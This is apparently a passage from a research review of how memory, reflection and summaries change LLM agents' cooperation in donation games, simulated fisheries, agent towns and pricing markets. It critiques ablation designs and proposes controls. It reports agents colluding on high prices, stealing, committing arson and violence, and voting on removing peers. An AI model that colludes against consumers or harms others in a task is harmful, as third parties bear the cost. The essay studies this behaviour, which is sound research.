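Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the bottom two conditions. With TrueSkill's default settings, a 3-point gap means the answer with reflections would rank above the one without about 70% of the time. Park and colleagues describe the gap between the full version and the one with no memory as eight standard deviations, which makes the effect sound larger than it is. Those standard deviations measure uncertainty about each rating, which shrinks as more people take part.

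One character, Maria, had to suggest a birthday present for an acquaintance called Wolfgang. Without reflections, she didn't know what he liked, despite having talked to him many times. With reflections, she suggested books or software for composing music.

The experiment's raters judged whether an answer was believable, not whether the character was cooperative. A believable character can be selfish or vindictive, so reflections might make a character's grudge more convincing and the character less cooperative.

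The ratings do not support Du's claim that characters without reflection became repetitive within 48 simulated hours. Every character had reflection during that time, and interview answers produced without reflections ranked second, above those written by people. Du also says the village showed months of coherent social behavior, but it ran for two game days.

Du's Voyager example has a similar problem. He writes that this Minecraft-playing agent reached milestones 15.3 times more slowly without its skill library, but his own table gives the same number for Voyager's advantage over earlier Minecraft agents, which is a comparison between finished systems. Du concludes from such examples that memory often matters more than which model an agent uses. Park and colleagues' ablation used a single model, so it can't support that conclusion either.

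### Reflection in a donation game

Few studies have removed reflection or summaries from agents in social dilemmas. Four non-exhaustive arXiv searches for ablations of reflection or memory in social dilemmas, repeated games, agent societies and negotiation found only a handful. Monoli and colleagues switched reflection on and off, but most of the difference they attributed to it also appeared in their control.

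*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. In each round of its donation game, the software pairs agents at random, and one agent in each pair can give up 1 point so that the other gains 5. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can never return the favor. Instead, the recipient posts a public message about the donor, ranging from praise to criticism, that later partners can read. The agents also reflect on how to serve their own long-term interests, and the software stores these reflections.

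In the ablation, the agents acted only on the current situation and the public messages. The table shows cooperation rates averaged over five runs.

| Model | With reflection | Without reflection | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 0% | −73 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | −69 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 98% | −1 |
| o4-mini | 98% | 97% | −1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 100% | 100% | 0 |
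| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 94% | 99% | +5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 100% | +6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 98% | +38 |

Removing reflection lowered average cooperation from 86% to 74%, but no single model changed by close to 12 points. With reflection, Qwen3 and GPT-4o mini both cooperate most of the time, though Qwen3 does so less often. Without it, Qwen3 always defects, while GPT-4o mini almost always cooperates. This is strong evidence that the effect of memory in a social dilemma depends on the model, at least for the two models whose cooperation collapsed.

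Gemini's increase is less certain. Its cooperation rate with reflection has a standard error of 22 points, so some runs must have been far more cooperative than others. The rate also rose to 91% when Zhu and colleagues kept reflection but removed the prompt's explanation of the game's equilibria. The increase without reflection may therefore have little to do with reflection itself.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that weaker reasoners need reflection and strong ones don't. Their results for the four chat models don't fit this conclusion. They don't count these as reasoning models, yet all four cooperated at least 98% of the time without reflection.

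The ablation may also have taken away reasoning time. Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct normally answer directly, whereas o4-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning mode reason before they answer. For the first two, the reflection step may have been the only chance to work out that generosity would benefit them in the long run. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the chat models also answer directly and cooperated anyway. Along with the reflection step, the ablation may have removed the agents' private record of their own past interactions, which the full version includes.

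Zhu and colleagues also tested a drastic form of summarization by replacing each public message with a single digit. When the prompt explained that 1 was a positive signal and 0 a negative one, o4-mini cooperated 99% of the time, about as often as with full messages, while Qwen3's rate fell from 69% with full messages to 36%. When the prompt didn't explain the digits, o4-mini's rate fell to 20%, while GPT-4o mini's stayed at 99%. The effect of a summary can therefore depend on whether the prompt explains how to read it, and the explanation matters more for some models than for others.

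### Simulated societies and repeated negotiations

In *NetworkGames* (2025), agents with assigned personalities play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbors in a network. Removing the record of past rounds with each partner left cooperation at about 49%. Removing information about the neighborhood's overall behavior cut cooperation from about 45% to 25%. The researchers infer that personality drives these agents more than reciprocity does.

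Average cooperation can stay the same when agents stop reciprocating, because they may cooperate more with defectors and less with cooperators. An unchanged average therefore doesn't rule out an effect of the record on reciprocity. The information about the neighborhood may also have made up for some of the missing history. A test for reciprocity would compare how the agents respond to cooperation and to defection, with and without the record.

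*From Blueprint to Reality* (2026) reports a much larger effect in a simulated society. Removing the module through which agents learn norms reduced the number of lasting cooperative pairs by 73.3%, but reduced a measure of reciprocity between particular agents by only 17.5%. How important the module appears therefore depends on the measure used.

*LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) tested summaries of past episodes in a long series of social interactions. Each summary contained an overview of the episode, negotiation strategies, and information about the other character. Removing any of these parts made GPT-4o perform worse in the harder scenarios. Summaries of 300 words worked better than those of 50 or 1,000. Since removing a part could also shorten the summary, a fair test would replace the part with other text of the same length.

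Other long-running simulations measure outcomes other than cooperation. *CitySim* (2025) scores agents in its ablations on how human they seem, as Park and colleagues did. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) ran a small society for 52 simulated weeks with its memory module off, and every agent survived. The researchers rightly draw no conclusions about behavior, since they had no matching run with memory on.

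### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest kept the model the same and varied the software, the reverse of the usual design. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Entrants built agents for text-based scenarios such as haggling over fruit, organizing a strike and negotiating an alliance between villages. Twenty-five teams submitted a final agent.

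All the final agents ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, with the same limit on model calls per step. Some entrants complained that the evaluation model changed partway through the contest, but the change affected their preparation and not the final comparison.

In the main evaluation, Elo ratings ranged from 1588 to 1412. By the standard Elo formula, the top agent would do better than the bottom one in

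1 / (1 + 10^(−176/400)) ≈ 73%

of comparisons. Only five agents did significantly better than the organizers' baseline, which had a rating of 1477. The five best agents and the baseline then played one another, and the previous leader, in2ai_megamind, finished last by Elo. Three other ranking methods put it fourth. Different software can therefore noticeably change how well one model cooperates, but the ranking also depends on the partners.

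None of the spread can be attributed to memory specifically, because every Concordia agent has a long-term and a working memory, and the entries differ in many other ways. For example, in2ai_megamind chooses among several "expert" personalities, while the winner of the final round, taehun_cgcal, looks for common ground with its partners. An entry whose description lists memory as one of its three main parts placed 14th, but it also has its own negotiation techniques and reputation system.

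The effect of memory could be larger than the 176-point range, since a good memory could have compensated for poor planning in the same agent. Smith and colleagues have made the agents' code available, so other researchers could replace the memory in each agent and run them again. Repeating the runs with a second model would show whether the same memories work best for both models.

### Why removing one component at a time misleads

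Suppose an agent's log and one of its reflections both record a partner's betrayal. The agent cooperates 40% of the time when it sees either record or both, and 90% when it sees neither. A researcher who removes one record at a time will find no effect and might conclude that memory doesn't matter, even though removing both would raise cooperation by 50 points.

Fully showing how each component's effect depends on the others requires testing every combination, which takes 2ⁿ conditions for n components. Park and colleagues tested four of the eight combinations of observations, plans and reflections. They removed plans only after removing reflections, so the resulting 1.24-point loss might have been different if reflections had still been available.

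In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), removing one of the modules that govern social behavior did modest damage, but removing all of them made the society's relationships collapse. With GPT-4o mini, one module had an estimated effect of about zero in the full system, but a clearly positive effect once the researchers removed another. Memory components could compensate for one another in the same way, although the modules in this study aren't memories.

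Tasks outside social settings provide cleaner evidence. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) built agents from interchangeable parts and tested them on DeliveryBench, where an agent works as a courier in a simulated city and is scored on its hourly profit. They used GPT-5 mini throughout and averaged the results of three runs.

Replacing a basic memory with MemoryBank raised profit from 8.54 to 30.67 for agents that alternate between reasoning and acting, and from 6.18 to 26.78 for agents that plan first. Better memory had a weaker and less consistent effect on agents that use plain step-by-step reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that a memory helps only if its form suits the way the agent reasons. A researcher who removed MemoryBank from the step-by-step agents could easily conclude that it contributes little.

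*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) shows that the estimated value of reflection depends on which kinds of memory are compared. Agents attempted each task several times, with a memory that held a record of earlier attempts, reflections on those attempts, or both. The researchers trained the agents separately for each kind of memory.

| Memory contents | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
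|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

The reported 11.0-point improvement from reflection in MineSweeper comes from comparing reflections alone with the record alone. Removing reflections from the full memory lowers the MineSweeper score by only 4.9 points and slightly raises the Webshop score. Removing the record raises the score in all three tasks, perhaps because reflections give the agent shorter and more focused guidance.

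An ablation can also fail to separate the effect of how a memory works from the effect of what it contains. *Memory Transplants for LLM Agents* uses a 2×2 design to vary the mechanism (how the system stores and retrieves experiences) independently of the experiences themselves. It moves memory systems from programming to mathematics, and covers five systems and two small models.

Transplanting a memory mechanism helped some systems and harmed others. Transplanting the stored experiences gave little benefit over having no memory when agents could read them but not add new ones. The weaker model gained up to 15 percentage points from a transplant and the stronger one up to 7, so the effect of memory again depended on the model.

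Researchers could run a similar experiment in a repeated game by giving each agent either its usual reflection system or a plain list, then filling that memory with material from either a friendly or a hostile game. If agents with hostile memories defect under both systems, the content matters more than the mechanism. Most existing ablations can't separate the effects of the two, because removing the reflection system also removes everything it has written.

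Stored content can influence an agent simply by giving it something to copy. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new task closely resembles one in a retrieved record, the agent often produces an output very similar to the recorded one. Mistakes in memory can therefore spread to later tasks, and even records of apparently successful work can mislead the agent.

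If agents also repeat the actions in retrieved records when they play games, an observer could mistake the repetition for a disposition, such as a grudge. Consecutive rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma are nearly identical, so an agent that retrieves a round in which it defected might defect again, whatever its partner has done since. Xiong and colleagues did not test social dilemmas, but researchers could check for this effect by keeping the partner's moves in each retrieved record and changing only the agent's own.

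### Controls for removing reflection

Removing reflection also removes text from the prompt and, in many systems, extra model calls and time to reason. Each of these could change cooperation by itself.

| What else the ablation removes | Suitable control |
|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | Neutral text of the same length, in the same place |
| Extra model calls | The same number of calls, in which the model restates events without drawing conclusions |
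| Time to reason before acting | The same amount of private reasoning, which the software then deletes |
| Facts repeated from the log | A summary of the same facts, written by code |
| Advice about this particular partner | A reflection of the same length from a different game |

A separate call can affect an agent's later decisions only through the text it leaves in memory. Running the usual reflection calls and discarding the results would therefore not be a useful control for the extra calls, and the replacement calls have to leave some text in memory too.

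When a model reflects and chooses an action in the same call, the reflection can influence the choice even if the software never stores it. Three conditions would separate the effect of memory from the effect of reasoning: reflecting and storing the result, reflecting without storing it, and not reflecting at all. Comparing the first two measures the effect of memory, and comparing the last two measures the effect of reasoning. For Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 in the donation game, this would show whether losing memory or losing reasoning made them defect. The effect of reasoning could be large, since Liu and colleagues found that removing written reasoning roughly halved the average effect of a longer history.

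*Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) compared a structured notebook with simpler aids in simulated negotiations. Without help, the agents reached the same outcome in all 15 runs of each main condition. Outcomes varied more when the model recorded the state of the negotiation in the structured notebook. The researchers also gave agents without a notebook more room to write, tried three notebooks with general headings, and let agents reflect privately in any form they liked. Every run in these conditions still ended in the usual outcome. This is good evidence that the content of the notes mattered, and not just the extra text or the act of reflecting.

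Two studies of non-social tasks keep more of the original procedure. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets an agent try a task twice and reflect in between. Its control keeps the second attempt but replaces the reflection with the raw record of the first attempt and a general instruction to improve. On a navigation task, the control agent learned more slowly and ended with a lower reward, so the second attempt alone doesn't explain the benefit of reflection.

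The control in *Reflect After Failure* (2026) keeps the reflection step but removes scores and failure-type labels from what the model reflects on. In a repeated game, the equivalent would be to have the model reflect on a log that hides its partner's moves. If it still wrote that the partner couldn't be trusted, the suspicion would come from the model or the instructions, not from the partner's moves.

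## Simulated commons and the credit given to models for sustainability

When a simulated resource lasts, researchers usually credit the model that ran the agents. The best-known example is GovSim, a simulated commons in which Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the fishery, pasture and river versions. GPT-4o's groups sustained the resource for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs (53.3%), Claude 3 Opus's in 7, GPT-4-turbo's in 6, Qwen-110B's in 3 and GPT-4's in 1. The other 11 models' groups did not sustain it for 12 months in any run.

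Piatti and colleagues conclude that only the most powerful models can reach a sustainable outcome. They suggest that the others fail because they can't work out how greedy catches will affect the resource over time. But all of these groups used the same memory configuration.

### What the agents carry from month to month

Before each harvest, the prompt gives the rules, the date and a list of dated "key memories". In the first month, the fishery list has one entry, which records that the lake holds 100 tons of fish. Later entries record how much the agent wanted to catch and how much it caught. Their fixed wording suggests that code writes them.

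A moderator called the mayor opens each monthly discussion by reporting the catches. After the discussion, the model receives the full conversation and writes down anything its agent needs to remember for planning. One sample note records an agreed limit of 10 tons per person. The agents also have a reflection step adapted from the Generative Agents design.

The model therefore writes an important part of its own memory. If one model notes the agreed limit and another notes only that the meeting was friendly, only the first gets a useful reminder before the next harvest. Piatti and colleagues report no experiment that removes the notes or reflections or changes how many memories an agent sees, and their description doesn't specify several of these choices.

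### Three experiments that changed the memory indirectly

Removing the monthly discussion raised overuse by 22%, but it also removed the conversations that the model takes notes on. It may have removed the mayor's report too, since the mayor speaks in the discussion. Part of the increase could therefore come from missing records rather than the loss of negotiation. Letting the agents talk without keeping notes would separate the two effects.

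In another experiment, Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. They call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" Groups lasted four months longer on average. In the fishery, the survival rates of Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku rose from 0% to 100%, while Llama-2-13B still collapsed in the first month. Llama-3-70B's survival rate also rose from 0% to 100% with the river but stayed at 0% with the pasture.

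Adding this sentence edits the agents' memory, and for some models it turned certain failure into certain success. The result doesn't show that moral reasoning was responsible, because the sentence also gives agents the sustainable limit, which the software has already calculated. A suitable control would state the same number without mentioning what everyone does.

After three months, the third experiment added a newcomer with no record of the group's history, and GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. But the newcomer's prompt also described someone who only wants money and doesn't care whether any fish remain, and the original four agents received a new line about caring for their village. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of the missing history. A newcomer with ordinary goals and no history would be a better test.

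### Which conclusions depend on the memory

Seven of the 16 models, including Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, collapsed in the first month in all 15 runs. They had no past months to remember at that point, so a longer window, better notes or different reflections could not have prevented this. Most objections about memory therefore don't apply to the finding that these models overuse the resource at the first opportunity, though the finding still depends on the prompt, as the added sentence shows.

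Piatti and colleagues tested the models on single decisions outside the simulation, giving each model 150 problems on each of four skills, such as choosing a sustainable catch alone. Scores on that skill explained 92% of the variation in survival time. This supports a real difference in ability between the strongest and weakest models, but it is weaker evidence about the models in between, because so many of the others had survival times of about one month.

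No model chose a sustainable catch in more than 30% of these single decisions, yet GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo sustained the fishery in every run. Something in the full simulation must have helped them, most likely the discussion. The discussion can affect the next harvest only through what the agent remembers of it, so for models that survive the first month, success could depend heavily on the notes.

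The conclusions about the stronger models' survival rates, their ranking, and the size of the benefit from discussion are therefore specific to this memory configuration. The ranking is uncertain anyway, since GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo are only two runs apart. The explanation that models can't foresee the effects of overuse is also less secure for groups that last a few months, because a clear table of the shrinking stock might let the same model notice the problem without foreseeing it.

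### The 2025 reproduction

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery simulation with eight of the original models, and the results held up. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o again lasted 12 months in every run, and the other six again failed within one or two months. The team ran each model three times and otherwise used the settings in the original configuration files, so the agents presumably had the same memory. The study confirms that the results are repeatable with that memory, but doesn't test whether they would hold if the memory were changed.

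The software or the scoring seems to have changed between the two studies. Five agents who empty a 100-ton lake in the first month catch an average of 20 tons each, but Curvo and colleagues report an average of 32.7 tons for Llama-2-13B, which never lasted longer than a month. This discrepancy is a reason not to compare the two studies' catches closely, though it affects the pass-or-fail outcomes less.

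The extensions give better evidence of which results can be credited to a model. DeepSeek-V3 sustained the fishery in every run, while GPT-4o-mini emptied it in the first month. But GPT-4o-mini lasted 12 months with the universalization sentence, and in a version where agents share the work of removing trash from a house. Curvo and colleagues consider the fishery and trash versions mathematically equivalent, but of the 11 models that played both, three lasted the year in every fishery run and eight did so in every trash run. Translating the fishery prompts into Japanese made little difference.

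They also mixed models. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished in the first month, heard the others propose a limit, and then cut its catch. All of these groups lasted the year. GPT-4o-mini's weights were the same in both months, so the change came from its prompt. The smaller lake may have contributed, but the remembered conversation probably did too. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, only one run in three survived, because the first harvest did more damage.

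### Agents that write laws and agents told whom to trust

Two studies from 2026 build on GovSim with newer models. In Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, agents can propose laws as short Python programs, vote on them and live under the ones that pass. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round to stay in the game. Eight models played five 12-round games in each condition.

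With plenty of fish, the share of groups that finished without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75.0% with them. The increase is suggestive at best, since its p-value is 0.035 before correction for multiple tests and 0.211 after. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, the share was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. Either giving the models more time to reason or starting the group with a stocked treasury raised the share with laws to 27.5%.

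Agents record a memory after each round, and Rehm did not vary this step. The laws may also partly substitute for memory. A catch limit written as code applies every round, whether or not the agents remember agreeing to it, whereas a spoken agreement in GovSim lasts only while it remains in some agent's notes. Laws could therefore help forgetful agents most, and comparing groups with and without notes would show whether they do.

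Rehm's strongest evidence comes from replays, in which every model votes on the same law in the same situation. A law that removes a member passed 8% of the time when the preview named the victim and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. In another replay, one sentence of framing raised agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Researchers could study memory in the same way by presenting the same harvest decision with different notes about the previous month.

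In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) used the system prompt to tell agents, before any fishing, how they regard each other, for example that two agents trust or distrust one another. The researchers tested four models with five runs per condition, and the same rule always determined which history agents could see.

In groups of three, agents with fully positive relationships scored clearly higher on sustainability than agents with fully negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Whether positive relationships led to better results than leaving relationships unstated depended on the model. In groups of five, Llama-3.3-70B improved substantially in several conditions, GPT-4.1 barely changed, and GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B sometimes got worse. Even stating that all relationships were neutral changed the results.

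These statements resemble what a model might write in a reflection, such as "I can rely on Kate". Shen and colleagues show that such sentences can affect a commons even when they aren't based on anything that happened. They didn't study sentences that agents write for themselves, which would usually be based at least partly on events in the game and would change over time.

### Emergence World

The same problem of credit arises in longer and more complicated simulations. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents. Four of the towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. Agents could earn and transfer credits, propose laws, steal, punch each other and burn buildings. They died if their energy ran out.

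| Town | Agents alive at the end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 58 proposals and no violent crime, theft or arson |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Crime throughout the run |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | Violence, then extinction within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Little crime, no votes, then extinction |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | Many votes, and crime that rose and then leveled off |

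Press coverage credited or blamed the models for the outcomes. Fortune (2026) presented 183 crimes and extinction as the outcome of Grok's simulation and zero crime as the outcome of Claude's. The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry titled *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), whose AI-generated summary blames Grok for the collapse and says Claude and Gemini maintained order. Akkil and colleagues, however, rate violence in the Gemini town as extreme.

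They are inconsistent about whether the model caused the results. They call the model the only experimental variable and write that a high crime count is "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions", but in their limitations section they ask readers not to treat the results as causal claims about the models. They ran each town several times and found similar overall outcomes, but report detailed results for only one run of each.

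The towns also differed in a few ways besides the model. Each agent's prompt included the name of the model that powers its "brain", so the instructions differed between towns. Context windows (how much text a model can take in at once) stayed at each vendor's default. The Grok agents used a variant without reasoning.

Memory is another difference. The prompt includes stored memories, compressed summaries of experiences and conversations, a section on relationships, and "soul" entries, which are core beliefs that take priority over everything else. Agents write many of these texts themselves and can also keep diaries. Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the project's public description, adds that the system uses recursive summarization, which can gradually lose details. All the towns had the same memory software, but after a few days their agents were reading very different accounts of their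 lives. No town was run with any part of this memory removed.

This probably matters more in some towns than in others. In the Grok town, one agent punched another on the first day and the victim hit back within the same minute. Long-term memory can hardly explain the start of that feud, though it may have helped keep it going. The GPT-5-mini agents cast no votes, so they must have died from lack of energy. To stay alive, they had to earn credits and recharge over several days. A simple reminder in the prompt might have helped them do this, but nobody has tried it.

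The mixed town is the clearest sign that behavior didn't depend on the model alone. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. Kade, a Claude agent, had no recorded violations in the Claude town. In the mixed town, after another agent burned down its home, Kade threatened that agent and stole from it twice. Kade's threat listed the earlier fires, which its memory must have preserved, so its behavior depended on the neighbors, the memory and the model together.

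### Where similar models disagree

| Study | Models | Horizon | Memory configuration | Property credited to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | 16, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4o | 12 months | Dated memories, notes and reflections | Ability to sustain a resource |
| Curvo and colleagues | 8 of the same models and 4 others | 12 months | Original settings | The same ability, and influence over weaker models |
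| Rehm | 8, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini | 12 rounds | A memory recorded after each round | Preference for its own survival over a peer's |
| Shen and colleagues | 4, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B | 12 months | One rule for visible history | Sensitivity to stated relationships |
| Akkil and colleagues | 4, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast | 15 days | Memories, summaries, diaries and relationship labels | Stability, violence or collapse |

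Results conflict most sharply within a single study, where the memory software was the same. GPT-4-turbo sustained the fishery in all five runs and the pasture in none. Claude 3 Opus sustained the pasture in four of five runs and the river in none. Changing the story but not the arithmetic was enough to reverse the ranking of these two models, so differences in memory software aren't needed to explain why results for one model conflict.

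Comparing these studies cannot show how much memory contributes to their different results, because no two of them test the same model on the same task with different memories. For example, Claude 3 Haiku's groups emptied every resource in the first month, while a later Claude model kept a town of ten alive for 15 days. The two models are generations apart, and the tasks, tools and prompts differ as well as the memory.

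### A small test of the sustainability claim

A crossed experiment with two models and three memory configurations would fill this gap. Both models should usually survive the first month, since memory can't help a group that has already exhausted the resource. Neither should survive every run, because a 100% survival rate leaves no room for improvement. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o (40% survival) and GPT-4-turbo (20%) meet these conditions in the river scenario. A study today could use two newer models, chosen after a short pilot.

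| Memory | What the agent sees before each harvest |
|---|---|
| Original | GovSim's dated memories, with notes and reflections by the model |
| Full log | The stock, all catches and the conversation from every past month, copied by code |
| One-month log | The same information for the latest month only |

Comparing the original memory with the full log would show whether the model's own selection and writing matter. Comparing the two logs would show the effect of the history window. In each comparison, the important quantity is how much the gap between models A and B changes:

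D = (p_A1 − p_B1) − (p_A2 − p_B2)

Here p is a survival rate, and 1 and 2 are the two memories. With n runs per combination, the standard error of D is at most 1/√n. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 40-point change, with the usual 5% significance level split between the two comparisons. They would need

n = (2.24 + 0.84)² / 0.4² ≈ 59.3

or 60 runs for each of the six combinations, 360 in total. With the five runs that are common in this field, the standard error could be as large as 45 points. Detecting a 20-point change would take about four times as many runs as a 40-point one.

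The whole experiment would be affordable at about $2,900 in 2024 prices, based on Piatti and colleagues' estimates of $5 for a 12-month run with GPT-4o and $11 with GPT-4-turbo. Their runs used a temperature of zero, which makes a model pick its most likely output each time and could produce near-copies of the same game. The new runs should allow some randomness, as Shen and colleagues did by using a temperature of 0.8.

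The first harvest serves as a check on the prompts. There are no earlier rounds to remember, so each model should catch about the same amount under all three memory conditions. If it doesn't, the prompts differ in some other way.

If model A leads by a similar margin with every memory tested, the claim that it sustains this resource better no longer depends on GovSim's particular memory. If it leads only with the original memory, its advantage probably comes from the notes it writes, and a developer who gives both models a plain log shouldn't expect to see it.

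## Simulated markets and the credit given to models for collusion

The same restraint that preserves fish in a shared lake keeps prices high when sellers practise it. Researchers often attribute collusion in simulated markets to the model that runs the sellers. The evidence on memory is better for these markets than for simulated commons, because one study changed the sellers' memory one part at a time.

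### Why punishment needs a record

The worry that pricing software might learn to collude is older than language-model agents. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues studied sellers run by the Q-learning algorithm in the market that Fish and colleagues later adopted. A Q-learning agent keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from charging each possible price in each situation. In these experiments, the situation consists of the past prices that the agent remembers.

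Suppose two sellers can each choose among 15 prices. With a memory of one period, a seller's table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows, and with two periods it has 50,625. With no memory, the table has one row that covers every situation, so the seller can't punish a price cut. Neither can a language-model agent with a history window of 0.

Given enough time to learn, Calvano and colleagues' agents charged high prices. According to Fish and colleagues, these agents also answered price cuts with punishments that faded over several periods. But high prices alone don't show that sellers punish each other. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran seven conventional learning algorithms against one another for ten million periods in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. One of these algorithms, UCB, tracks only how often it has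 tried each price and the average profit that price earned, not its rival's prices. Yet two UCB sellers ended up close to the highest price buyers would pay. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices.

### High prices with GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

In their main experiment, Fish and colleagues used two GPT-4 sellers and did 21 runs with each of two prompts. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. The prompt that stressed only long-run profit led to higher prices than the one that also mentioned undercutting, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92.

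In February 2026, they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused prompt. Over the last 50 periods, the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, which are about 70% and 55% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. GPT-4 is therefore not the only model that sets high prices. A footnote about this rerun mentions a newer memory architecture, so the memory may have changed along with the model.

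To look for punishment, Fish and colleagues estimated how a seller's price depends on both sellers' prices one period earlier. With the profit-focused prompt, the result was

pₜ = constant + 0.484 · (own price)ₜ₋₁ + 0.103 · (rival's price)ₜ₋₁

The positive coefficient on the rival's price means that a seller tends to charge less after its rival has charged less. Each seller's price also depends on its own earlier price, which makes the response last for several periods. With the other prompt, both coefficients were smaller (0.280 and 0.022). Fish and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments.

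The estimated response is in the direction that description implies, but it is too weak to deter a price cut. If a rival dropped from 1.92 to 1.65 and stayed there, the seller would eventually lower its own price by only 0.103/(1 − 0.484) × 0.27, or about 0.05. The rival would then make about 39 per period, compared with 34 before the cut. Punishment remains possible, because a formula fitted to many small price changes might not capture a sharper response to a large one. Forcing one seller to cut its price partway through a run would be a more direct test.

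The formula also uses only the latest period, while the agents saw a hundred. It therefore can't show what the other 99 periods contribute.

### Implanted plans

Fish and colleagues edited their agents' notes with a method they call implantation. They returned to a point in a finished run, replaced a seller's plans with one sentence, erased its insights, and had the model set the next price. The market history stayed the same, and the rival had no chance to react.

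Three of the sentences warned against price wars. One advised the seller to "avoid constantly undercutting the competitor prices to protect profit margins". Fish and colleagues tried each sentence in periods 2 to 13 for both sellers in all 42 runs, which gave 3,024 decisions. On average, prices were 0.039 higher than in the original runs. Four other sentences, which recommended undercutting, lowered prices by 0.038.

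Fish and colleagues acknowledge that erasing the insights could have changed prices by itself. But they erased the insights in both experiments, so the 0.077 price difference between the two sets of sentences must come mostly from their content. This difference is about a sixth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, which is a substantial effect for one sentence on one decision.

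The implanted warnings show that a written fear of price wars can raise prices. They are weaker evidence that this fear keeps prices high in ordinary runs, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mention a price war. Fish and colleagues respond that some sellers may avoid price wars without writing about them. The warnings raised prices by only 0.020 in runs with the profit-focused prompt, compared with 0.058 in the others. Fish and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that the profit-focused sellers were already cautious, but those sellers may also have had less room to raise their prices.

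The study removed the notes from a GPT-4 seller that had no competitor, with 12 runs per condition. It never removed the notes from competing sellers or shortened their history.

| Notes carried to the next period | Runs that reached the monopoly price |
|---|---|
| Plans and insights | 12 of 12 |
| Plans only | 12 of 12 |
| Insights only | 11 of 12 |
| Neither | 6 of 12 |

In every condition, the model wrote plans and insights before choosing a price, and the software then erased some of them. The conditions therefore differ in memory but not in the opportunity to reason. The results also give a real example of components that can stand in for each other, because erasing either one made almost no difference while erasing both halved the success rate.

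A lone seller can't collude, so this experiment measures how well the model finds the best price. If someone repeated it with two sellers and prices fell without notes, the sellers might have stopped colluding, or they might just have become worse at finding profitable prices.

### One model under twelve designs

Bichler and colleagues provide the ablation that was missing. They rebuilt the seller of Fish and colleagues with Gemini 3 Flash, a model from Google, and had two copies compete in the same kind of market. To compare designs, they used a price-elevation index:

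Δ = (p − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the price that maximizes the sellers' joint profit. The table gives each design's index over the last 100 periods, averaged across five runs.

| History | Rival's past prices | How the seller sets its price | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 periods, listed | Visible | Any price | 0.97 |
| 100 periods, listed | Visible | One of 21 prices | 1.09 |
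| 100 periods, listed | Visible | Probabilities for 21 prices | 1.07 |
| 5 periods, listed | Visible | One of 21 prices | 1.13 |
| 250 periods, listed | Visible | One of 21 prices, every 50 periods | 1.00 |
| 250 periods, listed | Visible | Probabilities, every 50 periods | 1.04 |
| 100 periods, listed | Hidden | Any price | 0.56 |
| 100 periods, summarized | Visible | Any price | 0.53 |
| 100 periods, summarized | Hidden | Any price | 0.31 |
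| 100 periods, summarized | Hidden | One of 21 prices | 0.34 |
| 100 periods, summarized | Hidden | Probabilities for 21 prices | 0.24 |
| 250 periods, summarized | Hidden | Probabilities, every 50 periods | 0.14 |

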